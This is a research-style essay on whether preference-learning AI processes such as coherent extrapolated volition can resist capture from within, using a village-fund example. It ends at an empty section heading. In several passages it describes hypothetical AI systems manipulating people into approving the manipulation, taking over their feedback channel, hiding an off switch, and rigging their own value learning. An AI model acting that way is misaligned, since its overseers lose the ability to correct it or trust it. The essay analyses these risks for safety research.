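# Can a preference-learning process protect itself against takeover from within?

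## What the question asks

A preference-learning process forms and revises an estimate of what some people want, and that estimate guides action. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety have proposed such processes for more than twenty years, mostly as an alternative to writing human values into a machine by hand, which would require someone to get the values right in advance. But while the process is still learning, it can learn the wrong thing, and an agent with enough influence over the learning gains influence over everything the machine does afterwards. The question is whether the process can prevent a powerful new agent that arises inside it from turning it to the agent's own ends.

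Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argued against writing human values into an AI by hand. Suppose that what humans care about is a utility function (a number for how good an outcome is) made of, say, 245 parts added together, $U_1(x) + U_2(x) + \dots + U_{245}(x)$. A programmer who gives an AI ten commandments transfers, at best, rough copies of the first ten parts. The AI then pursues those ten and disregards the other 235, so it might keep people from harm even if that took away their liberty. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, drew on moral psychology and neuroeconomics to reach a similar conclusion, that human values are complex and hard to specify.

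A list also preserves the mistakes of whoever wrote it. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an AI safety wiki article, ancient Greeks program a superintelligence to maximize glorious deaths in battle. A list of today's values might look no better to later generations. Learning seems to help with both problems, and Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, likens it to how children acquire values as they grow up.

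### The parts of the process

Picture a village of a hundred households with a common fund, and an AI system that works out what the households want and spends the fund accordingly. The system starts from evidence: what the villagers say, how they vote, what they buy. Evidence of this sort is only ever a sample. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people care about much more than they can demonstrate through their actions, and he calls the task of predicting the rest the value generalization problem. (His own answer is to infer some values from others, on the view that human values have a rational structure.)

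To get from the sample to an estimate, the system needs hypotheses, meaning candidate accounts of what each villager wants, each with its own predictions of how she will behave. The most common link between wants and behaviour is Boltzmann rationality, a rule on which the probability of a choice $c$ rises with the utility the person expects from it:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

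The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably a villager picks what is best for her. At zero she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes closer to never making a mistake. Suppose that, when asked repeatedly, she chooses a new well over a new road about 88 percent of the time. A hypothesis on which the well is worth 2 units more to her than the road, with $\beta = 1$, predicts this rate. So does a hypothesis on which the *road* is worth 2 units more and $\beta = -1$, which means that she usually picks what she likes less. The second hypothesis is absurd, but no number of further choices between wells and roads will refute it. This problem is fairly general. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a learner that favours simpler hypotheses cannot always rule out the possibility that people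 are acting against their own preferences. The hypothesis the learner settles on therefore depends partly on what its designers assumed before there was any evidence.

The participants are the households whose preferences count and anyone else involved in the process, such as an adviser, a program that drafts budgets, or the learning system itself. Aggregation combines the preferences of several people or agents into one choice or ranking, through a method such as a vote, a weighted sum or a negotiation. The action that follows aggregation is mostly spending in the village, but it can also change the process by adding a member, adopting a new voting rule, or handing the whole job to a better system.

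Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe some version of this picture as the dominant approach in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. They count reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgments of its outputs) among the methods that assume it. They think the approach is mistaken, and would rather have each AI system follow norms suited to its social role, which the people affected would negotiate. Their objection is about whether preferences are the right thing to learn, but the problem of capture arises even if they are.

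### Two proposals

The best-known proposal is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. In his introductory example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in that sense his volition. CEV is a procedure for estimating the volition of humankind, meaning what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. The AI models individual minds, extrapolates them in those directions, and looks for wishes that agree across the population. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. Where the extrapolations disagree, the AI should not intervene. In Arbital's example, it protects people from being turned into paperclips, which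 nearly everyone would oppose, but does not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings. Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a starting point, because the extrapolated volition may rewrite or replace the procedure. He also considered a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no before the AI starts.

CEV is one case of indirect normativity, which EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines as an attempt to specify an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea, and Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gave what he believed was the first precise version. He proposed making a mathematical model of one human being, then defining an environment in which that modelled person can reflect for a very long time with powerful resources.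 The AI's utility function is whatever the person settles on. Christiano's *Indirect decision theory*, on Arbital, defines $U(w)$ as how good he would judge the world $w$ to be after an idealized process of reflection. The AI need not carry out the reflection, since it can act sensibly on its best guess about the result. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the definition to "the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$", which is exact although nobody can compute it. Christiano did not think his proposal solved the problem of controlling AI, only that it was the first precise goal that did not *obviously* lead somewhere terrible. In the later forum thread *What is paul-boxing?* he adds that an instruction like "do whatever it is that people want" is a much less fragile target than a direct description of human values.

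### Capture, and what it is not

Capture happens when the process's output stops following the preferences of the people the founders meant it to serve and, because of one agent's influence, follows that agent's preferences instead. A takeover from within is capture by an agent that belongs to the process, joined it later, or was produced by it. In this report, a "newcomer" is a powerful new agent that might do this, and a "guard" is a mechanism inside the process meant to prevent it.

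The definition becomes more precise if we write the output as $f(h, n)$, where $h$ is what the households want and $n$ is what the newcomer wants. Before any capture, $f$ depends on $h$, so if the households had wanted something else, the fund would have paid for something else. The newcomer has captured the process when a different $n$ would change the output but a different $h$, across a wide range of alternatives, would not. This test depends on what would have happened if those wants had been different, which the accounts can't show. If the village builds a harbour that the newcomer also happens to want, the process may still be responding to the households.

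An outside attack can do as much damage as a takeover from within, but it works differently. In the LessWrong thread *An argument against indirect normativity*, a commenter grants that a distant agent could use blackmail to gain control of an AI whose designers had not prepared for it. Such an outsider has to break in, and designers can at least monitor for that. A newcomer on the inside submits evidence, makes arguments, votes and drafts proposals like everyone else. Protecting against the newcomer requires telling good uses of these channels from bad ones, which seems considerably harder.

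Gradual value drift involves no $n$. Arbital describes a civilization that, with no interference from an AI, spends a thousand years modifying its own brains and accidentally ends up in permanent bliss. That might be a catastrophe, but it serves no agent's plan. The same goes for false convergence, in which a group settles on a shared error that nobody steered it towards. Legitimate changes of mind, by contrast, are the purpose of a learning process. Arbital's example is a man who wants revenge on the Capulet family until someone explains to him what revenge does to civilizations in the long run. A process that then stops helping him plan his revenge is still serving him.

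### Three test cases

Suppose a newcomer to the village wants a harbour. She shows the households that it would pay for itself in five years. They check her figures, agree, and tell the AI system to build it. She has moved the output towards what she wants, but this does not seem to be capture. Her success depended on what the households cared about, so the output still responds to $h$. If they had valued quiet mornings above money, the same figures would not have persuaded them.

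However, this verdict assumes that the supply of good arguments is limited, and that a newcomer who wanted a casino would have found nothing equally convincing to say. A sufficiently skilled persuader might be able to convince households of almost any character to choose either the harbour or the casino, just by choosing which true statements to make and in what order. The output would then depend on $n$ and hardly at all on $h$, and the newcomer would have captured the process without lying. This is a difficulty for CEV, which counts exposure to more arguments as an improvement. Yudkowsky admits that he does not know which arguments could persuade him.

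In the second case the newcomer forges the figures. Like Fred, who is wrong about which box the diamond is in, the villagers ask for a harbour because they have a false belief, but here someone has deliberately misled them. Had they cared about quiet, she would have forged a report on how quiet harbours are. Because she can fit the lie to what the villagers value, the output is the same across many different values of $h$. One lie about one harbour is ordinary fraud, but it becomes capture when she can do this for most decisions that matter. A process that obeys stated requests has no defence against this. CEV in principle does, because it discounts any wish that would not survive knowing the facts, but this works only if the liar has not also corrupted the AI's own picture of the facts.

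The third case is an adviser whom everyone comes to obey willingly. If he studies what the households want and recommends that, the output still responds to $h$ through him, and there is no capture. If he pursues his own ends and hides it, this is a case of deception. The hard version is when he is open about having his own aims and the households follow him anyway. Their wishes about wells and roads no longer affect the spending, though it would still change if they stopped wanting to follow him.

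This is probably not yet capture, as long as the villagers could stop obeying the adviser and their decision would take effect. Yudkowsky's proposal would also allow such an arrangement, since it lets humanity replace CEV with something else. But the arrangement would become capture if the adviser gained control of the voting rule or of how the village's children learn whom to trust, because he would then be producing the willingness to obey that had excused him.

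### Where the definition is unclear

The largest problem is that $h$ may not be fixed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that preferences shift with time and context. A commenter in the forum thread *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* goes further, saying that people's basic norms seem to leave their moral views very under-determined, and that the status games they play in their environment determine much of the rest. If so, a newcomer who changes the environment changes $h$ itself, which makes it hard to say what the output must depart from to count as captured.

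Judging the process by what people would want after ideal reflection helps with lies, but the answer still depends on how the reflection is set up. Yudkowsky concedes that slightly different histories of the same Fred, each given years of education, would probably write different AIs. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes a similar point about whether Christiano's modelled person should get hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at thinking, but being able to feel it may also be part of what makes them care about others. Each such choice by the designers could change what the reflection concludes, and therefore whether a process counts as captured or healthy.

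The words "one agent" also exclude some bad outcomes. Yudkowsky calls it a "real possibility" that 80 percent of humanity, once extrapolated, would vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. That would be oppression by a majority of the people CEV is meant to serve, but it would count as capture only if the majority acted so much as a unit that it made sense to call it a single agent. Bias that the founders built in is not capture either, because capture requires a change, though Yudkowsky grants that the programmers' choice of starting point could have a huge effect on everything that follows.

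Finally, it can be unclear whom the process should serve. Arbital's article proposes every living human, with equal weight, partly because that boundary is simple and easy to agree on. A commenter replies that a rich person might claim weight in proportion to present influence, that a traditionalist might want to include the dead, and that none of these options is an obvious point of agreement. The question is harder to settle when the process can admit new members. If the villagers give the newcomer a full vote, some of what she wants ought to affect the spending, so whether she has captured the process depends on how much influence she has.

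### Four routes

A newcomer could gain control at different parts of the process, which gives four main routes.

1. It can steer the evidence so that the learner arrives at convenient values, and in the case that Armstrong calls motivated value selection, the agent doing the steering is the learner itself.
2. It can be a hypothesis inside the learner, a danger that Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, raised when he noticed that the simplest mathematical description of a person might involve a far more powerful agent that is simulating that person.
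3. It can gain weight in the aggregation, sometimes from a tiny base: in a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with the observation that under one bargaining rule a sufficiently hostile 1 percent of the population could extract everything.
4. It can be a successor, an agent that the participants build to take decisions over from them, as might happen if CEV wrote its own superintelligence or if the person reflecting in Christiano's proposal built an AI to help with the thinking.

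## Why a stable process may still be a captured one

A newcomer who took over the village's common fund would presumably want to keep it. She would keep her aims while redesigning the system, correct any small drift back towards what the households want, and see no reason to change course. The process would then be stable in every ordinary sense, even though she had captured it. Stability alone therefore doesn't show that a preference-learning process is safe. Its safety also depends on what kind of stability it has and whose preferences it was following when it became stable.

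People use "stable" in at least three ways when they describe such a process. Here $v$ stands for the values that guide the process now, and $T(v)$ for the values that guide it after one round of revision, which might be new learning, further reflection or a rewrite of its own code. A process preserves its goals under self-modification if $T(v) = v$ for every $v$. It corrects small errors if, whenever its values start near some target $v^*$, each round brings them closer to $v^*$. It has settled if it has reached one particular $v$ for which $T(v) = v$, perhaps after many rounds that changed its values.

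Suppose the village's AI system undervalues quiet mornings by 10 percent. If it preserves its goals, it will still undervalue them by 10 percent after a thousand rewrites. If it corrects small errors, the error will shrink, provided that $v^*$ is what the households want and not what the newcomer wants. Knowing only that the system has no tendency to change therefore doesn't tell us how it treats quiet mornings.

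### Keeping the same goals

Researchers understand goal preservation best. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Armstrong, in *Closest stable alternative preferences*, calls it "almost a theorem" that such an agent is stable when it modifies itself or creates successors. The reasoning is short. Suppose an agent with utility function $u$ considers turning itself into an agent that pursues $u'$. It has to judge the switch by $u$, since that is the function it has now, so it will switch only if

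$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{future self pursues } u'] > \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{future self pursues } u]$$

A future self that is trying to get $u$ will normally get more of it than one trying to get something else, so the agent leaves its goals unchanged.

The word "almost" covers several caveats. Armstrong assumes that other agents care only about what the agent decides, not how it works inside, that nobody is pressing it to change, and that its limited memory and computing power don't affect its motivations. He also sets aside problems of self-trust and of acausal trade (deals between agents that cannot communicate but can predict each other). The assumption about outside pressure fails in the village, where a newcomer might offer to double the fund if the system changes its voting rule. That could look like a good trade by the system's present values. A commenter adds that a large expected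 gain might lead an agent to accept a rewrite that risks changing its preferences.

There are proofs for idealised agents. Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), considers an agent that rewrites itself only when the rewrite strictly increases value as it currently calculates it, and shows that this agent will not choose to modify its utility function or the rate at which it discounts the future. Everitt and colleagues, in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), show how much depends on the details of the calculation:

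- An agent that takes the effects of self-modification into account, and judges the future by its current utility function, will not modify itself.
- An agent that maximises the utility of the moment at every time step, as in reinforcement learning, has an incentive to modify itself.
- An agent that does not know it can modify itself may do so by accident, and perform badly as a result.

Even in the favourable case, the proof shows only that the agent keeps its utility function. The agent may still tamper with its percepts, the observations that the function takes as input. A newcomer could therefore capture the system without changing its goal of satisfying the households, by writing the survey results herself. Everitt and colleagues also point out that keeping a utility function helps little if the function was bad to begin with.

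It is unclear how far any of this applies to real systems, which are not ideal reasoners and may revise the procedure they use to approve revisions. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a revised procedure might have looser acceptance criteria, so a guarantee for the old procedure has to be checked again for the new one.

Armstrong is rather more confident of the converse, that agents that do *not* maximise expected utility have a reason to turn themselves into agents that do. Suppose the village prefers a well to a road, a road to a school, and a school to a well. If it starts with plans for a school, a trader can charge one coin to swap them for plans for a road, another to swap the road for a well, and a third to swap the well for the school. The village is then three coins poorer and has the plans it started with. Majority votes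 can produce cycles like this even when every household has consistent preferences, so a process that aggregates many people's wishes could easily be vulnerable. The pressure on an agent to change grows with the number of related decisions it makes, from none for a single decision to a lot for trillions.

An agent can avoid such losses without giving up its original preferences. Armstrong describes an "unlosing" agent, which keeps track of its past decisions and chooses differently whenever its preferences would lead it into a loss of this kind. He also describes an agent that makes a single choice among all possible decision procedures. But real agents can't store their whole history or foresee their whole future, so they need shortcuts, and different shortcuts lead to different results. An agent that roughly maximises $u$ may end up as a true maximiser of something other than $u$. This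 might give a newcomer an opening. Without attacking the village's goals, she could exploit the cycle until the system had to repair itself, and then suggest a repair that suited her.

### Stopping at the wrong place

Processes like CEV start without a finished utility function and revise values until they meet a stopping condition. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Armstrong worries about that condition. His main example is reflective equilibrium, the method in moral philosophy of adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit each other. A person using it stops when her morality is consistent and she no longer wants to change it. She starts from her original intuitions, but the stopping condition makes no reference to them. The final morality is judged by its own standards, and many different moralities would pass. A CEV that had gone badly wrong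 would be coherent and have no desire to extrapolate further, and Armstrong says this is all we would know about it.

He adds that errors tend to make such a process stop too early. If it ever stumbles into a state that approves of itself, it stays there. Some arithmetic shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose that reflection takes a hundred rounds and that each round carries a 1 percent chance of landing in a bad state of this kind. The chance of getting through all hundred is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent, so the process is more likely than not to end up stuck. (The 1 percent is invented, and a careful process might do much better.)

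The easiest way to reach such a state is to drop a value. Armstrong imagines someone trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. Balancing the two is complex, and discarding one makes the task much simpler. The discarded value is then unlikely to return, because she judges every proposal for restoring it by the values she has left. The process could also be hacked, in Armstrong's term, if someone exploring a possible future became so enamoured of it that she overwrote her earlier objections.

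False convergence of this sort can happen without anyone planning it, in which case it isn't capture. But a newcomer could exploit it. She might need to influence the village's system only once, to make it drop the value that stood in her way, which would be easier than controlling it for decades. The system would then preserve the result without her help. Its output would never again respond to that part of what the households want, even if she had left the village years ago.

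Some commenters on Armstrong's post think he is too pessimistic. One argues that dropping a value doesn't make a morality more consistent, since the result is inconsistent with the morality it came from, and that a process that noticed the mismatch could correct it. This seems right if the process keeps a record of its earlier values and gives that record some authority. But then the stopping condition is no longer purely self-referential, and Armstrong was objecting to conditions that are. The same commenter later gives an example that supports Armstrong. Westerners have mostly stopped valuing the honour of their ancestors, though it was roughly consistent with their other values, because it was expensive and the ancestors could not object.

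Another commenter suggests forbidding any resolution of a conflict that makes the morality simpler. Armstrong had similarly proposed that the final values should be about as complex as human values. Such a rule would block the crudest failures, but simplifying a morality is sometimes an improvement. For example, if someone has one set of moral rules for people of one race and a different set for everyone else, we want her to end up with fewer rules.

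Armstrong's remedies fall into four classes: making fewer errors, specifying most of the right values in advance, staying close to the starting point, and working out what bad stopping points look like in order to avoid them. Specifying the values in advance brings back the problems that made people turn to learning. Staying close to the start would limit how far a newcomer could move the process, but it would equally limit what the villagers could learn. A third commenter questions whether convergence should be the aim. He observes that societies have never arrived at a final set of values and suggests that it may be better to ask what we want the ongoing process to look like. A process that never settles avoids false convergence, but it also gives a newcomer more time to influence it.

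Stopping is weak evidence that a process has finished. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) found that language models told to improve themselves stop at very different points, and that a model's assessment of its own improvement can differ from its actual improvement.

### Can a good process protect itself?

A defender of preference learning could accept all of this and still be optimistic. The dangers above come from a process that doesn't care how it changes, but the people whom the process serves *do* care, and the process is supposed to learn what they care about. The argument goes like this:

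1. The process learns that people do not want anyone to capture it.
2. It acts on what it has learned.
3. It recognises an attempted capture in time.
4. It is able to stop the attempt.

If all four premises are true, attempts at capture fail even without a written rule against them. But each premise has to hold for the most capable newcomer the process will face, not just on average.

The first premise looks easy to satisfy. In his 2017 post *Corrigibility*, Christiano argues that even a rough model of human preferences would predict that people want a robot's off button to work and don't want the robot to lie. If an agent considers an action precisely because it is manipulative, the agent should have little trouble predicting that the person in charge would object. Yudkowsky suggested that this looks easy only from a human point of view. Christiano disagrees because he thinks judging whether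 a described plan misleads someone is easier than coming up with a good deception. He also expects that better predictors will make fewer mistakes about this, and that we will see plenty of evidence well before AI systems become superintelligent. But he limits most of these claims to situations like those the agent trained on.

So a process could probably learn the general preference, but people also have particular preferences that conflict with it. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (Wei Dai, 2022) lists some unflattering ones, including a lack of interest in arguments against one's current moral beliefs and many powerful people's preference for advisers who tell them what they already think. The households might agree that nobody should control the fund and also want their favourite adviser to rewrite the voting rule. A learner that picks up both preferences has to work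 out which one the villagers would give up, and a clever adviser will make sure that nobody asks them to choose.

Also, a process that keeps learning can unlearn. Abram Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) contains a neat version of this problem. Say that Alice *endorses* Bob's opinion about $x$ if, on learning it, she would adopt it:

$$P_{\text{Alice}}(x \mid P_{\text{Bob}}(x) = p) = p$$

An AI could endorse its own future self in this way about everything, so that what it believes today equals what it expects to believe later. Such an AI is very easy to correct in one respect. If it expects people to tell it on Wednesday that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it shuts down on Tuesday. But it treats all future feedback as legitimate, whatever its source. Demski thinks that if it can manipulate people into approving of the manipulation, or take over the feedback channel and tell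 itself that this was the right decision, it may very well do so.

A newcomer makes this worse. If the village's system predicts that she will have talked every household into wanting a casino by next spring, and it trusts its future beliefs completely, it has reason to start building now. She would have captured the process before persuading anyone. Demski proposes that the AI discount future beliefs it would reach through manipulation or a takeover of the feedback. This seems like the right response, but it means that premise 1 depends on a further condition. The process must already be able to recognise some captures in order to keep knowing that people oppose capture.

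### Acting on the preference

An agent can know that people object to something without caring about the objection. If it has goals of its own, it might know that people want to switch it off and treat this as a reason to hide the switch. Omohundro argued that almost all systems will protect their utility functions from modification, which would include modification by the people who built them.

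Christiano's answer is to build act-based agents, which act on people's short-term preferences, including the preference that the agent stay open to correction. Such an agent turns off when someone presses the button because that is what the person wants, so the design doesn't depend on delicately balanced incentives. He contrasts this with an agent that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it shares with its overseer (the person responsible for it). If the two differ even slightly over those goals, they become adversaries, and the agent stops accepting correction exactly when it needs it.

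This makes premise 2 more or less true by definition. If an agent acts on our short-term preferences and we are unhappy with how it responds to correction, it must be mistaken about what we prefer, which is a failure of premise 1. But the definition doesn't guarantee that any particular training method will produce such an agent.

The agent also has to weigh the preference correctly against others. Suppose a yearly audit costs 3 percent of the village fund and cuts the yearly chance of capture from 2 percent to 1 percent. The audit is worth paying for if capture is at least as bad as losing the whole fund for three years. Capture is probably that bad, since it might be permanent. But a system that concluded from people's spending that they are very impatient might skip the audit every year, even if it estimated everything else correctly.

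The agent may also stop acting on the preference after years of further learning. In *The alignment stability problem*, Seth Herd discusses the general problem of how to build an AI system that has the right goals and keeps them over the long term. A sufficiently intelligent agent will try to prevent its goals from changing, but Herd thinks the results about utility maximisers don't solve the problem for the systems that people are likely to build. A system that continues to learn after deployment will probably change its understanding of what its goals *mean* without deciding to change them. The village's system might learn what capture is from cases of bribery and forged ballots. Ten years later, with a much richer picture of how institutions work, it might classify an adviser's control over the voting rule as ordinary delegation. It would then allow that control while still describing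 itself as opposed to capture.

Herd also worries that a system with many goals might collapse into having just one as it reflects and modifies itself. That would be a serious problem for a process meant to balance the wishes of many people. Humans offer some encouragement, since most people who gain or lose a religion seem to keep wanting to help others and change only their beliefs about how to do it. But humans live for a few decades and can't edit their own minds, so it's hard to know how much encouragement to take. One commenter also notes that some people stop wanting to help others after five hours of sleep instead of eight. Another considers the problem pretty much solved by value learning. Herd replies that a value learner's interpretation of its central goal could change as well, and I don't see a good answer to this. In a September 2024 update, he wrote that he had found no work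 on the problem for complex systems with many goals. He now expects people to get around it by building AI that follows instructions, so that humans can notice and correct any drift. He says this creates a different severe problem, because it puts competing humans in charge of several AI systems that can improve themselves.

The last two premises require something else, because they concern the newcomer as much as the process. For premise 3, the process needs a way to tell an honest case for a harbour from persuasion that would have worked equally well for a casino, and it must apply this test before the newcomer controls the evidence the test depends on. Catching most methods of manipulation may not be enough, because Demski thinks that missing a few could easily be catastrophic. For premise 4, the process must have enough power over the newcomer when it notices her, and being right about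 what people want doesn't give it that power.

### The basin of attraction

No real process will learn people's preferences perfectly, so it matters a great deal whether a nearly good process tends to get better or worse. Christiano thinks it gets better if it is corrigible, meaning that it helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed, and leaves them in effective control. Most agents prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so an agent with a distorted picture of what its overseer wants will pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only approximately, it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. Agents that start out with different, slightly wrong preferences therefore all move towards the same place. On this view, designers need to get close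 enough for the process to correct the remaining errors.

A toy rule shows what a basin is. Let $e$ be the size of the process's error, and suppose that each round of revision turns it into

$$e' = 2e^2$$

If the process starts with an error of 0.4, the error shrinks to 0.32, then 0.20, then 0.08. If it starts at 0.6, the error grows to 0.72 and then to 1.04. The edge of the basin is at 0.5, where the error stays constant. This example isn't a model of any actual system, but it shows two features of basins that matter for capture.

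It can be hard to tell whether a process will recover from its starting error. After two rounds, a starting error of 0.49 has fallen to 0.46 and a starting error of 0.51 has risen to 0.54. Anyone who can measure the error only to within 0.1 can't tell the process that will recover from the one that won't.

The other is that a basin protects much better against accidents than against opponents. A process with no error can recover from a single push of 0.4. But if a newcomer adds a push of 0.15 in every round, so that $e' = 2e^2 + 0.15$, the error rises from zero to 0.15, 0.20, 0.23 and 0.25, seems for a while to be levelling off, and then passes 0.5 in the tenth round. Any steady push above 0.125 will eventually drive the error past 0.5, whatever the starting point. Christiano hopes that AI systems will gracefully correct the errors that are *probable*, but a newcomer who wants the fund will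 look for improbable ones and repeat them.

Christiano says that his argument isn't at all formal and that some small changes to a mind would undoubtedly knock it off course. He hopes to design agents so that the changes likely to happen are not of that kind. An agent can change in too many ways to check one at a time, but a single mechanism could cover them all if the agent notices that it is drifting and cares enough to report it. That mechanism may fail when a change damages the agent's ability to notice drift or its motivation to report it. Demski wants to make a similar argument for his own proposal. He says this would require a measure of how good an approximation is, such that processes scoring well on it cannot go catastrophically wrong, and he does not claim to have one.

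Jeremy Gillen argues against the basin more directly in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He asks us to imagine building a new kind of cargo ship when we can test it only on a lake. Lake tests will soon let us fix the leaks and the drag, but they won't reveal the flaws that matter in a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. To find those, we need a theory of storms. Similarly, people can test an AI system while it has little control and hasn't thought much about itself. After it has helped to run ten large research projects and redesigned parts of itself, it may discover that it has goals that neither it nor its testers noticed during testing. Its willingness to be corrected doesn't help much, because it can't report a flaw that it doesn't know about. If engineers spot a fault and train against it, they may not know whether they have removed the cause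 or taught the system to pass the test.

Gillen agrees that each fault caught improves the odds a little, but he concludes that this way of reaching corrigibility is "near guaranteed to fail". That seems to me more confident than his method allows. He thinks up flaws that could survive testing and judges how plausible they are, and he admits that this could lead him to overestimate the risk. But the weaker claim, that important problems will remain after testing has found all it can, is convincing, and it applies especially to capture. A village can test its process against petty fraud and ordinary lobbying, but those tests don't show whether the process would withstand someone far more capable than all the households together.

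Dai's objection would hold even if the AI were perfectly corrigible. The overseer and the AI together form a larger agent, whose values may be a distorted version of what the overseer truly wants. A corrigible AI would preserve this distortion. To conclude that the combination is safe, we would need a second basin of attraction, around the overseer's true values, that draws in the humans as well. If it exists, AI systems that try to learn human values directly could also fall into it, and corrigibility would lose much of its advantage. One commenter defends Christiano by arguing that corrigibility at least avoids locking in the wrong values. Dai is unconvinced, because an overseer with bad preferences about how to form preferences can lock in many mistakes without the AI's help.

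Another commenter on Dai's post asks whether a series of steps, each of which seems reasonable to the people alive at the time, could lead to several stable outcomes, some of which we would now consider terrible. He thinks it would be astonishing if there were only one. The AI shapes the society that people grow up in, those people then correct the AI, and nobody has to deceive anybody. If he is right, a newcomer may not need to push the process out of its basin. Whenever the households would accept either of two steps, she could choose the one that leads towards what she wants. They would approve of every step, so a process that relies on their objections would not correct any of them.

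## Learning that the learner cannot steer

The AI system that runs the village fund is the best placed to capture it. If some conclusions about what the households want are easier to act on than others, the system has an incentive to gather evidence that leads to the easier ones. One safeguard would remove this incentive by preventing the system's actions from affecting what it concludes about people's preferences.

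Armstrong traced this motivated value selection to a difference between learning facts and learning values. An agent learning new values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to learn and how likely it is to manipulate the learning. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) developed a fuller theory in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, which studies an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it.

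### Two definitions

The agent takes $n$ actions and receives an observation after each one. The full list of actions and observations is its history, $h_n$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. An environment $\mu$ determines how likely each observation is. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior $\xi$, which gives each environment a probability. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every complete history. A learning process $\rho$ gives the probability of each reward function given a complete history, $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$.

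This notion of learning is very permissive. It includes rules under which the correct reward function is whatever the agent has written in its own notebook, so we need a further condition to exclude them.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if there is some $\eta$, a probability distribution over reward functions that depends only on the environment, such that for every $R$ and every complete history

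$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

Facts about the world determine which reward function is correct, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which world it is in.

A process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot change what it should expect to conclude. Let $e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R$ be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after the history $h_n$. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history $h_m$, the expected average

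$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. The agent can still expect to learn something, but it can't choose the direction in advance.

### Choosing whom to ask

Armstrong and colleagues describe a child who wants to know which career to pursue and will accept the answer of whichever parent it asks. The child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor". The banker's reward function $R_B$ is easy to satisfy and yields 10, while the doctor's, $R_D$, is hard to satisfy and yields 1.

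If the child asks its mother, the correct reward function becomes $R_B$ for certain and the child receives a reward of 10. If it asks its father, the function becomes $R_D$ and the child receives 1. The child is hardly learning, since it chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask. The process is riggable because its expected conclusion depends on the child's action, and a child that maximises reward will ask its mother.

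Now suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because it then gets $10 - 1 = 9$ rather than 1. But asking her lowers the reward from 10 to 9 under $R_B$ and from 1 to 0 under $R_D$, so the child accepts less reward under either function in order to end up with the one that is easier to satisfy.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. Roughly, unriggability means that the agent faces the same mixture of candidate reward functions on average whichever policy it follows, so a policy that did better under every candidate would also do better under the mixture, and the agent would choose it. For any riggable process, the reward functions can be relabeled so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty.

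The village's system could do something similar if it could choose which households to survey. It would visit those whose wishes are easy to satisfy, and could capture the process this way without anyone lying.

### Settling the question with a coin

Suppose instead that the mother is equally likely to give either answer. The child can wait for her and lose 2 units, or toss a coin and lose nothing, counting heads as "banker" and tails as "doctor". Armstrong's forum post *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes a similar choice between waiting for a human to confirm the correct reward function and picking one at random.

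Either way, the expected conclusion is $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$, so the process is unriggable. But the child will toss the coin. It treats the toss as a way of learning which career is right, so it values the toss at $\tfrac{1}{2}(10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) = 5.5$ and waiting at only 3.5. If the mother's answer is the one that matters, and the wrong career is worth nothing, then the toss is really worth 2.75, less than waiting, because it agrees with her only half the time.

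We can show that the process is influenceable by treating the mother's answer and the way the coin would land as two facts about the environment, with all four combinations equally likely. In one of these environments, she would say "banker" and the coin would land tails. A child that hears "banker" becomes certain of $R_B$ without knowing how the coin would land, so $\eta$ must give $R_B$ probability 1 in this environment. A child that sees tails becomes certain of $R_D$ without knowing what the mother would say, so $\eta$ must also give $R_D$ probability 1 there, which is impossible.

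The damage can be worse than noise. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play chess as White or Black, depending on a coin toss, and is meant to win with whichever side it gets. Before the toss, it can swap the goals but not the sides, so that it is rewarded when its own side loses. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

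### How the two properties are related

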